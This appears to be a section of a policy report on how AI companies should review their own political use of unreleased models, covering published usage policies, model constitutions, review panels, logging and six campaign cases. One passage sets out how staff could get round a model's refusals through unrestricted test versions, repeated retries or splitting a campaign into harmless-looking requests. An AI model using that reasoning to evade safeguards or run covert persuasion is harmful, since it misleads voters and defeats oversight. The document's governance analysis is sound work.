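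The 2025 versions of the Model Spec also had a rule about political content that users pass on to others. The model could write general arguments, speeches and slogans, but not persuasive material tailored to exploit the characteristics of particular people or demographic groups. For example, it could write a mailer on electricity prices, but not one that played on the fears of elderly widows. Late in the year, the document also contained OpenAI's promise not to allow its models to be used for scaled manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI did not limit that promise to customers, so it comes close to binding the company itself, although using them for an honest campaign wouldn't breach it.

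Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. Anthropic trains Claude to treat political views with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor" (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). On Claude.ai, it reinforces this training with instructions in the system prompt, but an internal version may not have those instructions.

Claude can help with campaigns and still be even-handed. Anthropic tests Claude with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and it lists creating campaign content as an example of a legitimate request. If Claude refused to write the policy team's honest mailers, it would be failing at what the company trains it to do. According to the constitution, Anthropic's interests should also get no special weight in Claude's answers, so Claude should be just as willing to help the union campaign against Anthropic.

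Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse even Anthropic if it asks for help concentrating power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons that people seizing power have historically needed soldiers, officials and employees, who could refuse, and that AI could remove this check by doing their work, so Claude should refuse too. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power is gained openly and through a fair process, and whether courts, elections and the press can still hold it to account.

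On these criteria, Claude would have little reason to refuse the policy team. Voters would decide the measure in a fair election, and a later legislature could pass another audit law. That might change if the company campaigned through a committee that posed as a local residents' group, because the campaign would no longer be open. But Claude would need to know about the disguise, and someone could ask for a mailer about school budgets without mentioning it.

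### When staff have a version that doesn't refuse

A model's refusals limit its developer only if the developer's staff can't easily bypass them. In Anthropic's tests of covert influence campaigns, the fully trained models refused nearly every task, but the unrestricted versions the company uses for testing did not. An employee with access to an unrestricted version could therefore bypass the refusals.

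Employees could also get around the ordinary version's refusals. In simulated conversations about influence operations, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time. If each new attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting through, someone who tried twelve times would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94¹²). A customer who kept trying might lose the account, but an employee would face that risk only if someone monitored internal use. The employee could instead split the campaign into requests that each look harmless.

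Refusals can still make misuse harder to hide. If only five people can use the unrestricted version, a policy team that wants to run fake accounts has to persuade one of them to help, and that person can say no or report it. But the ordinary version's refusals offer very little protection if everyone on the research staff can use the unrestricted one. The strength of this safeguard therefore depends on how many people have access, who approves it and whether the company keeps logs, none of which is determined by the model's training.

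Anthropic can also change what its models refuse by revising the constitution or training a model that doesn't follow it. Anthropic says in the constitution that it has internal mechanisms to stop its official channels from training or using Claude harmfully, and that it wants to strengthen them so that outsiders can trust the company more easily. Outsiders can't tell whether these mechanisms cover a ballot campaign without seeing them at work.

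California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, though possibly only where catastrophic risk is involved. For the other documents in the table, enforcement is up to the company that wrote them.

| Document | Whom or what it covers | Text that matters for in-house political use | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies | Customers; staff not mentioned | "Your use of OpenAI services" | OpenAI, by cutting off access |
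| Anthropic's usage policy | Users of its products; staff not mentioned | "anyone who submits inputs" to its "products or services" | Anthropic's Safeguards Team |
| Meta's terms for Llama | People who use the downloadable models | Ban on "creation or promotion of disinformation" | Meta, with little view of actual use |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Persuasion no longer tracked since April 2025 | OpenAI; California, within limits |
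| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Threshold for harmful manipulation, set at severe harm | Google DeepMind; perhaps California |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's models | No manipulation of users; no exploitative political tailoring (2025 versions) | OpenAI, through training |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic's mainline Claude models | Refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even for Anthropic | Anthropic, through training |

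## When in-house political use should need review

AI developers have published few rules for their own policy teams, so a company that wants to limit its political use of an unreleased model has to write new ones. Research on internal AI use can help, although most of it is about preventing catastrophes.

Forethought comes closest to covering elections. Its candidate rules extend to AI that could do the work of campaign managers and lobbyists. Its main remedy is to make these abilities public wherever possible. It thinks sharing strategic skill widely is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though it wants military abilities kept under close oversight. If a developer holds a model back, Forethought wants trusted outsiders, including auditors, legislators from several parties, journalists and academics, to get the same access as the company's executives. Failing that, it would want them to be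 able to monitor every use through saved transcripts.

In the opening example, sharing the model would remove the policy team's advantage only if the union also got it. Giving journalists the transcripts would reveal the company's plan to them mid-campaign. Forethought designed these remedies to stop people from seizing power, and they fit a legal ballot campaign less well.

Its advice on logging is easier to apply to campaign work. Some AI research could help someone plant a hidden allegiance to one person in a future model, and Forethought suggests that companies could allow such research by default, log it, and later check the logs against each researcher's official duties. Projects that use a lot of computing power could need approval from more people. A company could treat campaign work the same way, since most of it is harmless and a problem might be visible only in the pattern of use.

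Stix and colleagues argue that staff should commit to internal rules comparable to customers' terms of use. Under their tiered access, security researchers might get full use of a new model while product and sales teams got little or none, and a policy team would presumably belong with sales. The board that oversees internal deployment could review usage every day. Political persuasion is among the abilities that worry them, but their proposed policy sorts people mainly by job and clearance and doesn't single out campaign work.

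Someone also has to check that a company follows its rules. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose borrowing internal audit from banks and listed companies, where auditors examine how the organisation manages its risks and report directly to the board. Their subject is catastrophic risk. The reporting template by Delaney and colleagues includes persuasion only as an ability that a misbehaving model might use on people, for example to sway safety decisions. The harms it lists are sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse and theft of the model. Of these four works, only Forethought's makes recommendations directly about elections.

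### Features that separate ordinary speech from use needing review

None of these works sorts campaign uses by how much review they need. The features, the verdicts on six cases and the replies to objections below are a proposal based on the evidence. None of the organisations above has endorsed it.

**The model is unavailable to others.** Exclusive access sets this use apart from ordinary corporate speech, but it can't justify much review by itself, because companies have many things their opponents lack, such as in-house economists and private polls. Delaney and colleagues suggest judging an internal model by what it adds to the models already on sale. For a campaign, that means comparing its persuasive effect with that of the best public model. Cost can also restrict access, and Forethought would apply its rules even to a shared model if only a few people could afford to run it at full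 strength.

**The developer made the model more persuasive or removed its refusals.** Training a model to persuade is deliberate and leaves evidence, such as the training data and the saved version of the model. A reviewer can check whether it happened without judging any message. Nobody outside the companies knows how much a developer could gain this way, which is a reason to review the model before it reaches voters.

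Public models already write honest campaign material when asked, so a policy team that wants a version with refusals removed should have to explain what the ordinary one refused to do. The explanation may be innocent, because safety rules sometimes block harmless election work.

**The model speaks to voters directly or at scale.** A person can read forty mailers before they go to the printer, but not 775,000 conversations, the number that the company in the earlier example needed to overturn a two-point result. At 37 checkable claims each, those conversations would contain about 29 million claims, and if 16% were inaccurate, voters would hear roughly 4.6 million inaccurate claims. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different experiments, but it shows why checking the finished text isn't enough once the model talks to voters itself.

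**The company uses its customers' data.** People who ask a chatbot about their mortgage or their health have not agreed to help its maker win a referendum. The company's opponents may be customers too. If the union's organisers draft their leaflets with the developer's chatbot, its records could contain their arguments, their budget and their list of undecided districts. A bought voter file couldn't contain this kind of information, though there is no documented case of a developer reading an opponent's chats to help win a campaign.

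**The company hides its role.** *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that AI companies may use their own systems to turn public opinion in favour of further AI development. It cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site meant to discredit critics. This may be the case involving the AI "journalists" and Build American AI's contractor, where any link to a developer is disputed.

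**Customers are barred from the same use.** A developer that bars customers from mass-producing campaign messages has trouble defending an exemption for its own staff. The scope of such a ban can also be unclear. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) sorts test questions under a version of OpenAI's policy that banned campaign material aimed at specific demographics. It classes a request for persuasive phone scripts as borderline and a request for help targeting undecided voters as a clear violation. A customer ban shouldn't determine by itself whether in-house use needs review, because a company could then avoid review by loosening its rules for customers.

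Hiding the company's role and using customers' chats without consent are wrong whichever model is used, so a company should ban them outright. The more of the other features a political use has, the more scrutiny it needs.

### Six cases

The verdicts in the table apply to an unreleased model. The last column separates what published work supports from what is new.

| Case | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
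| Public comment letter | No review | New argument |
| Strategy memo on a ballot measure | Record only | Extends published advice to log internal use |
| Testing thousands of advert variants | Prior approval, once per campaign | New argument, by analogy with sign-off for large research projects |
| Automated conversations with voters | Ban until the model is on sale | New argument |
| Scoring voters from user data | Ban without explicit consent | Matches EU law on targeting online political adverts; otherwise new |
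| An executive's personal super PAC | Ban | New argument; published advice says safeguards must bind senior staff |

No review is needed if, for example, a state agency asks for comments on a draft audit rule and the company's policy team uses the unreleased model to write a twelve-page reply. The company signs the reply, the agency publishes it, and officials who have read hundreds of such letters judge its merits. Opponents, such as a union, can answer every point. The unreleased model might find a stronger legal argument than a released one would, but the agency would want to hear that argument anyway.

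That changes if the model writes 20,000 letters for other people to send, because the company would be manufacturing evidence of public opinion. The company should need prior approval if the senders read and agreed to their letters, and it should ban the practice if the senders didn't know about them.

Voters never see a strategy memo. To write one, the policy team might ask the model which arguments defeated similar measures and which counties to visit, and companies have always asked consultants such questions in private. Some review could still be justified because a very good strategist could help a campaign more than a very good copywriter, and every later decision might follow from the memo. There is no evidence yet that any model is that good. Keeping a record of the model's use would take the team almost no effort and would let an auditor check later whether the work went beyond a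 memo. If tests showed that the model predicted voters' reactions much better than professionals do, prior approval would make more sense.

Testing adverts is ordinary campaign work, and the model mainly helps by writing more of them. Suppose it writes 2,000 versions and the team wants 500 paid volunteers to rate each one. At £12 an hour and five minutes per rating, that would cost £1 million. If the model could reliably pick the best 50 in advance, rating only those would cost £25,000. The company would then have an advantage in choosing messages as well as in writing them.

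The ratings could also serve as training data for persuasion, so a campaign could produce a more persuasive model without anyone deciding to build one. Approval should require that the results are kept out of training and that a person checks every advert that runs. One approval for the whole campaign would be enough, since reviewing 2,000 drafts would waste time.

Automated conversations with voters have the most features that count against them. Opponents can't use the model, nobody checks what it tells each voter, and some developers forbid their customers to use models this way. A model that talks to 775,000 members of the public is also already in public use, even though none of them can buy it. The company should finish its usual pre-sale safety tests before the model talks to voters.

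The company would lose little by waiting until the model is on sale, because existing public models already persuade people well in conversation. After release, it would still be sensible for a developer that bars customers from running political persuasion chatbots to require prior approval for its own. The ban needn't cover research with paid volunteers who know they are in a study, since a company needs such studies to measure how persuasive its model is.

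Scoring voters means predicting from their data who is undecided or likely to vote. Campaigns did this with commercial voter files long before chatbots, so prior approval would be enough for a company that does the same. Using private chats is different because people wrote them for another purpose, and a general clause in the terms of service isn't meaningful consent to political use.

Grouped figures are harder to judge. A count of how many users in each county ask about electricity prices identifies nobody, but the company's policy team can still use it to decide where to campaign. The company could publish the figures before using them, so that the union could plan with the same information.

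The last case is a founder who uses the unreleased model to plan a super PAC's campaign. The founder's money is private, but the model belongs to the company, much like a corporate jet. A board can let an executive borrow the jet and bill them at the charter price. An unreleased model has no market price, and lending it for free could be a gift from the company to the super PAC. The simplest rule is that nobody may use an unreleased model for an outside political committee in a private capacity, though the founder can still buy a subscription to the public model.

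The same rule should apply to an engineer who volunteers for a candidate the founder opposes. OpenAI's president and some of its employees backed opposite sides in the Bores primary, so a rule that bound only one side would soon cause trouble. The rule needn't cover someone who asks for help with a letter to the local newspaper. If the company itself wants to help the super PAC, it can do so in its own name, with board approval and a proper report of the gift.

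### Who should review

The reviewer has to be able to refuse the person making the request. A lawyer who reports to the head of policy could approve the advert tests but would find it hard to refuse a request from the chief executive.

Gomez and colleagues compare audit teams of employees, outside firms and mixtures of the two. Employees know the systems and can see sensitive records safely, but outsiders may see their audits as "marking one's own homework". Outside firms look more independent, but they know less about how the company works and have to be given more of its secrets. Gomez and colleagues find that a permanent head of audit who can bring in specialists gives a developer the most flexibility, and they warn against letting people audit controls they recently helped design. For campaigns, that would rule out a reviewer who had left the policy team a few months earlier.

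But auditors work too slowly to approve campaign work. High-risk areas typically get an audit once a year, and even a "rapid" review takes six to eight weeks. For a vote on 3 November, a six-week review that started after 22 September would not finish until after the vote. Auditors are better suited to checking the records afterward.

Prior approval needs a small standing panel that can answer within a few days. Its members could be an independent director, a lawyer from outside the policy team and someone from outside the company. They would ask whether the model is on sale, whether anyone trained it to persuade, whether the message carries the company's name, whether someone checked the claims and whose data the campaign used. These are mostly questions of fact, so the panel wouldn't have to decide whether the audit measure is a good idea.

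Stix and colleagues suggest that an oversight board could eventually consist of people from government agencies. That may make sense for national security, but it is a bad fit for elections because officials would be deciding what a company could say about their own policies. In the United States, this would also raise First Amendment problems.

### What to record, and when to publish it

Forethought wants developers to tell trusted outsiders who uses their AI, for what and with how much computing power, and to publish a redacted version. For political work, a useful record would contain:

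- who made the request, their job and whom they were working for
- which version of the model they used, including any persuasion training or removed refusals
- how much computing power the work took
- what kind of work it was, and which committee received it, if any
- the final material that reached voters, and who checked its claims
- any approval or refusal, with the reasons

Staff would have to label their own political requests, and some would forget or lie. A company could search its logs for unlabeled ones, much as Anthropic searched customer conversations to estimate how many were about elections. If 5,000 employees each sent 50 requests a day and mentioned elections as often as US customers did, in about 0.51% of conversations, the search would find about 1,275 requests a day, most of them probably idle questions. A reviewer could check a sample and look closely at requests from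 the policy team, the executives' offices and anyone using an unrestricted version.

Besides the quarterly reports, Delaney and colleagues recommend an update within 14 days after a change that undermines the company's earlier case for safety. Elections need a faster schedule. If the company started a campaign on 1 October, its next quarterly report would come out nearly two months after the 3 November vote. Even with a 14-day limit, the company would not have to disclose work that started after 20 October until after the vote. Federal law already requires 24-hour reports of larger independent expenditures in the last weeks before an election, and a company could adopt a similar rule for itself.

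| Information | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| That the company is using an unreleased model in a particular campaign | Everyone | Within 14 days, or 24 hours in the last month |
| The model's persuasive effect compared with the best public model's | The panel, then everyone | Before the first approval, then at the model's release |
| Messages sent to voters | Everyone | When the company sends them |
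| Strategy memos, drafts and advert tests | The panel and the auditors | A public summary 90 days after the vote |

The 90-day delay is arbitrary. It should be long enough to cover a recount or runoff and short enough that people still remember the campaign.

### Objections

Review could discourage legitimate speech, especially near a vote. A policy team with six weeks of campaigning left would lose about an eighth of its time to a five-day wait, and it might decide not to answer a false claim that the union made in the final weekend. This objection is strongest against a rule that covers every political sentence, which is why comment letters need no review and memos need only a record. A team that wants to reply within the hour can write the reply itself or with a public model, without review. The remaining burden falls on using the unreleased model, which the union doesn't have.

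Reviewers may also favour their own side. Asking them questions of fact helps, but people may demand more evidence for facts they dislike. This bias would be hard to spot inside one company, because nearly all the requests would support the company's position, whether it wanted stricter or lighter AI rules. An auditor could test for it by sending the panel pairs of invented requests that differed only in the side they took. If the panel approved an advert against the audit measure but refused the matching advert for it, that would suggest a bias the company needed to fix. The same test could compare companies, such as one that backs Public First and one whose executives back Leading the Future.

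**Exposed strategy.** A complete record of a campaign would be valuable to its opponents, and a court might order the company to hand it over. Keeping the record confidential until after the vote addresses deliberate disclosure but not leaks. The company can reduce the danger by showing the panel less. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and didn't inspect most of the sensitive evidence, according to Gomez and colleagues. A panel could likewise accept a signed statement that nobody had used customers' chats. This would do little to catch a manager who lies, so auditors should be able to inspect the logs themselves after the vote.

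The company would still be judging itself, and good paperwork doesn't prove that controls work. Gomez and colleagues note that the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but hadn't fixed the known weaknesses that attackers used. Independent directors don't fully solve this, because they have a duty to the company, and the company wants the measure to fail. Stix and colleagues add that an outside board is only as strong as its protection from being overruled or disbanded, and point to what happened to OpenAI's previous board.

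An outside member who can publish a dissent would be harder to ignore than one who can only vote. This wouldn't make the panel impartial, but the public would know that somebody had objected. Publishing the number of refusals would help less, because a panel that approved all ten requests might have received only harmless ones.

**Consultants.** The policy team could avoid the rules by hiring a consultancy and giving it early access to the model as a "tester". Anyone with early access should therefore have to accept the same limits as staff by contract. The contract should also give auditors access to the consultants' records, because Build American AI twice blamed vendors for work done on its behalf. Using only public models would be acceptable, since the campaign's opponents can buy them too, but the ordinary rules against fake accounts and hidden sponsors would still apply.

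If one developer holds back and a competitor with opposite politics doesn't, the first could lose a vote it cared about. How much it gives up depends on how much better its model is than the public ones. A model a tenth more effective would rarely change a result, so the developer would lose little by holding back. If the model were far better, the developer would give up much more, but a competitor's unrestricted use of such a model would also do it more harm, so both companies would have reason to want a shared rule. Forethought similarly argues that even powerful people benefit from safeguards against coups as long as they don't know who will be in a position to seize power, and AI developers don't know who will have the best model next autumn.

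A company could also promise to hold back only while its main competitors did the same. That is reasonable if outsiders can check the promise, since otherwise a rumour about a competitor would be enough to end it. If a competitor does stop holding back, the company should still campaign only honestly and under its own name, even if the competitor uses fake accounts.

### Using only what customers have

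A much simpler rule would limit staff's political use to the models and permissions that customers have. Published work offers some support for this. Stix and colleagues want staff rules comparable to customers' terms, and Delaney and colleagues exclude from their reports any internal system that is no riskier than the company's public ones. The rule needs no panel, and nobody has to read anyone's political messages before they go out.

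| Case | OpenAI's staff on customer terms | Anthropic's staff on customer terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment letter | Unclear, because customers may not use the service for lobbying | Allowed |
| Strategy memo | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing thousands of advert variants | Probably banned as scaled messaging | Allowed if truthful and openly sponsored |
| Automated conversations with voters | Banned | Allowed if the chatbot says that it is AI |
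| Scoring voters from user data | Impossible, because customers can't see other users' chats | Impossible, for the same reason |
| An executive's personal super PAC | Office work only | Allowed within the same rules as any customer |

The rule works well for user data and the executive. It also gives the company a way to value its help for campaign-finance reports. Because a public model has a price, the company could charge for the policy team's work at customer rates and report that figure to a committee or an election authority.

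If OpenAI's staff had to follow customers' terms exactly, they might not be able to use ChatGPT to write a comment letter to a regulator about a rule on ChatGPT. A company that adopted this simple rule would need an exception for signed letters, or a clearer definition of lobbying for staff and customers. The rule's effects would also depend on how strict each company is with customers. Under the rule, Anthropic's policy team could run a chatbot that argued with voters but OpenAI's couldn't, although voters have the same interest in accurate answers from either.

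"Customers" also needs a careful definition, because a developer that gave early access to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, could say the model already had customers. A better test is whether the opposing campaign could buy the model today and use it for the same task. Private exceptions for favoured partners should fail this test too.

The simple rule is also hard to enforce without records, so it still requires light logging. People who use an unreleased model all day for other work will sometimes ask it about the campaign, then take its ideas to the public version. Logs wouldn't stop this, but they would show whether someone asked an occasional question or developed the whole campaign plan with the model.

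Customer access is probably the best default for material that reaches voters, and the panel could then review only requests for exceptions. The policy team would have to explain why the public model wasn't good enough, and the panel should see the test results before it agrees.
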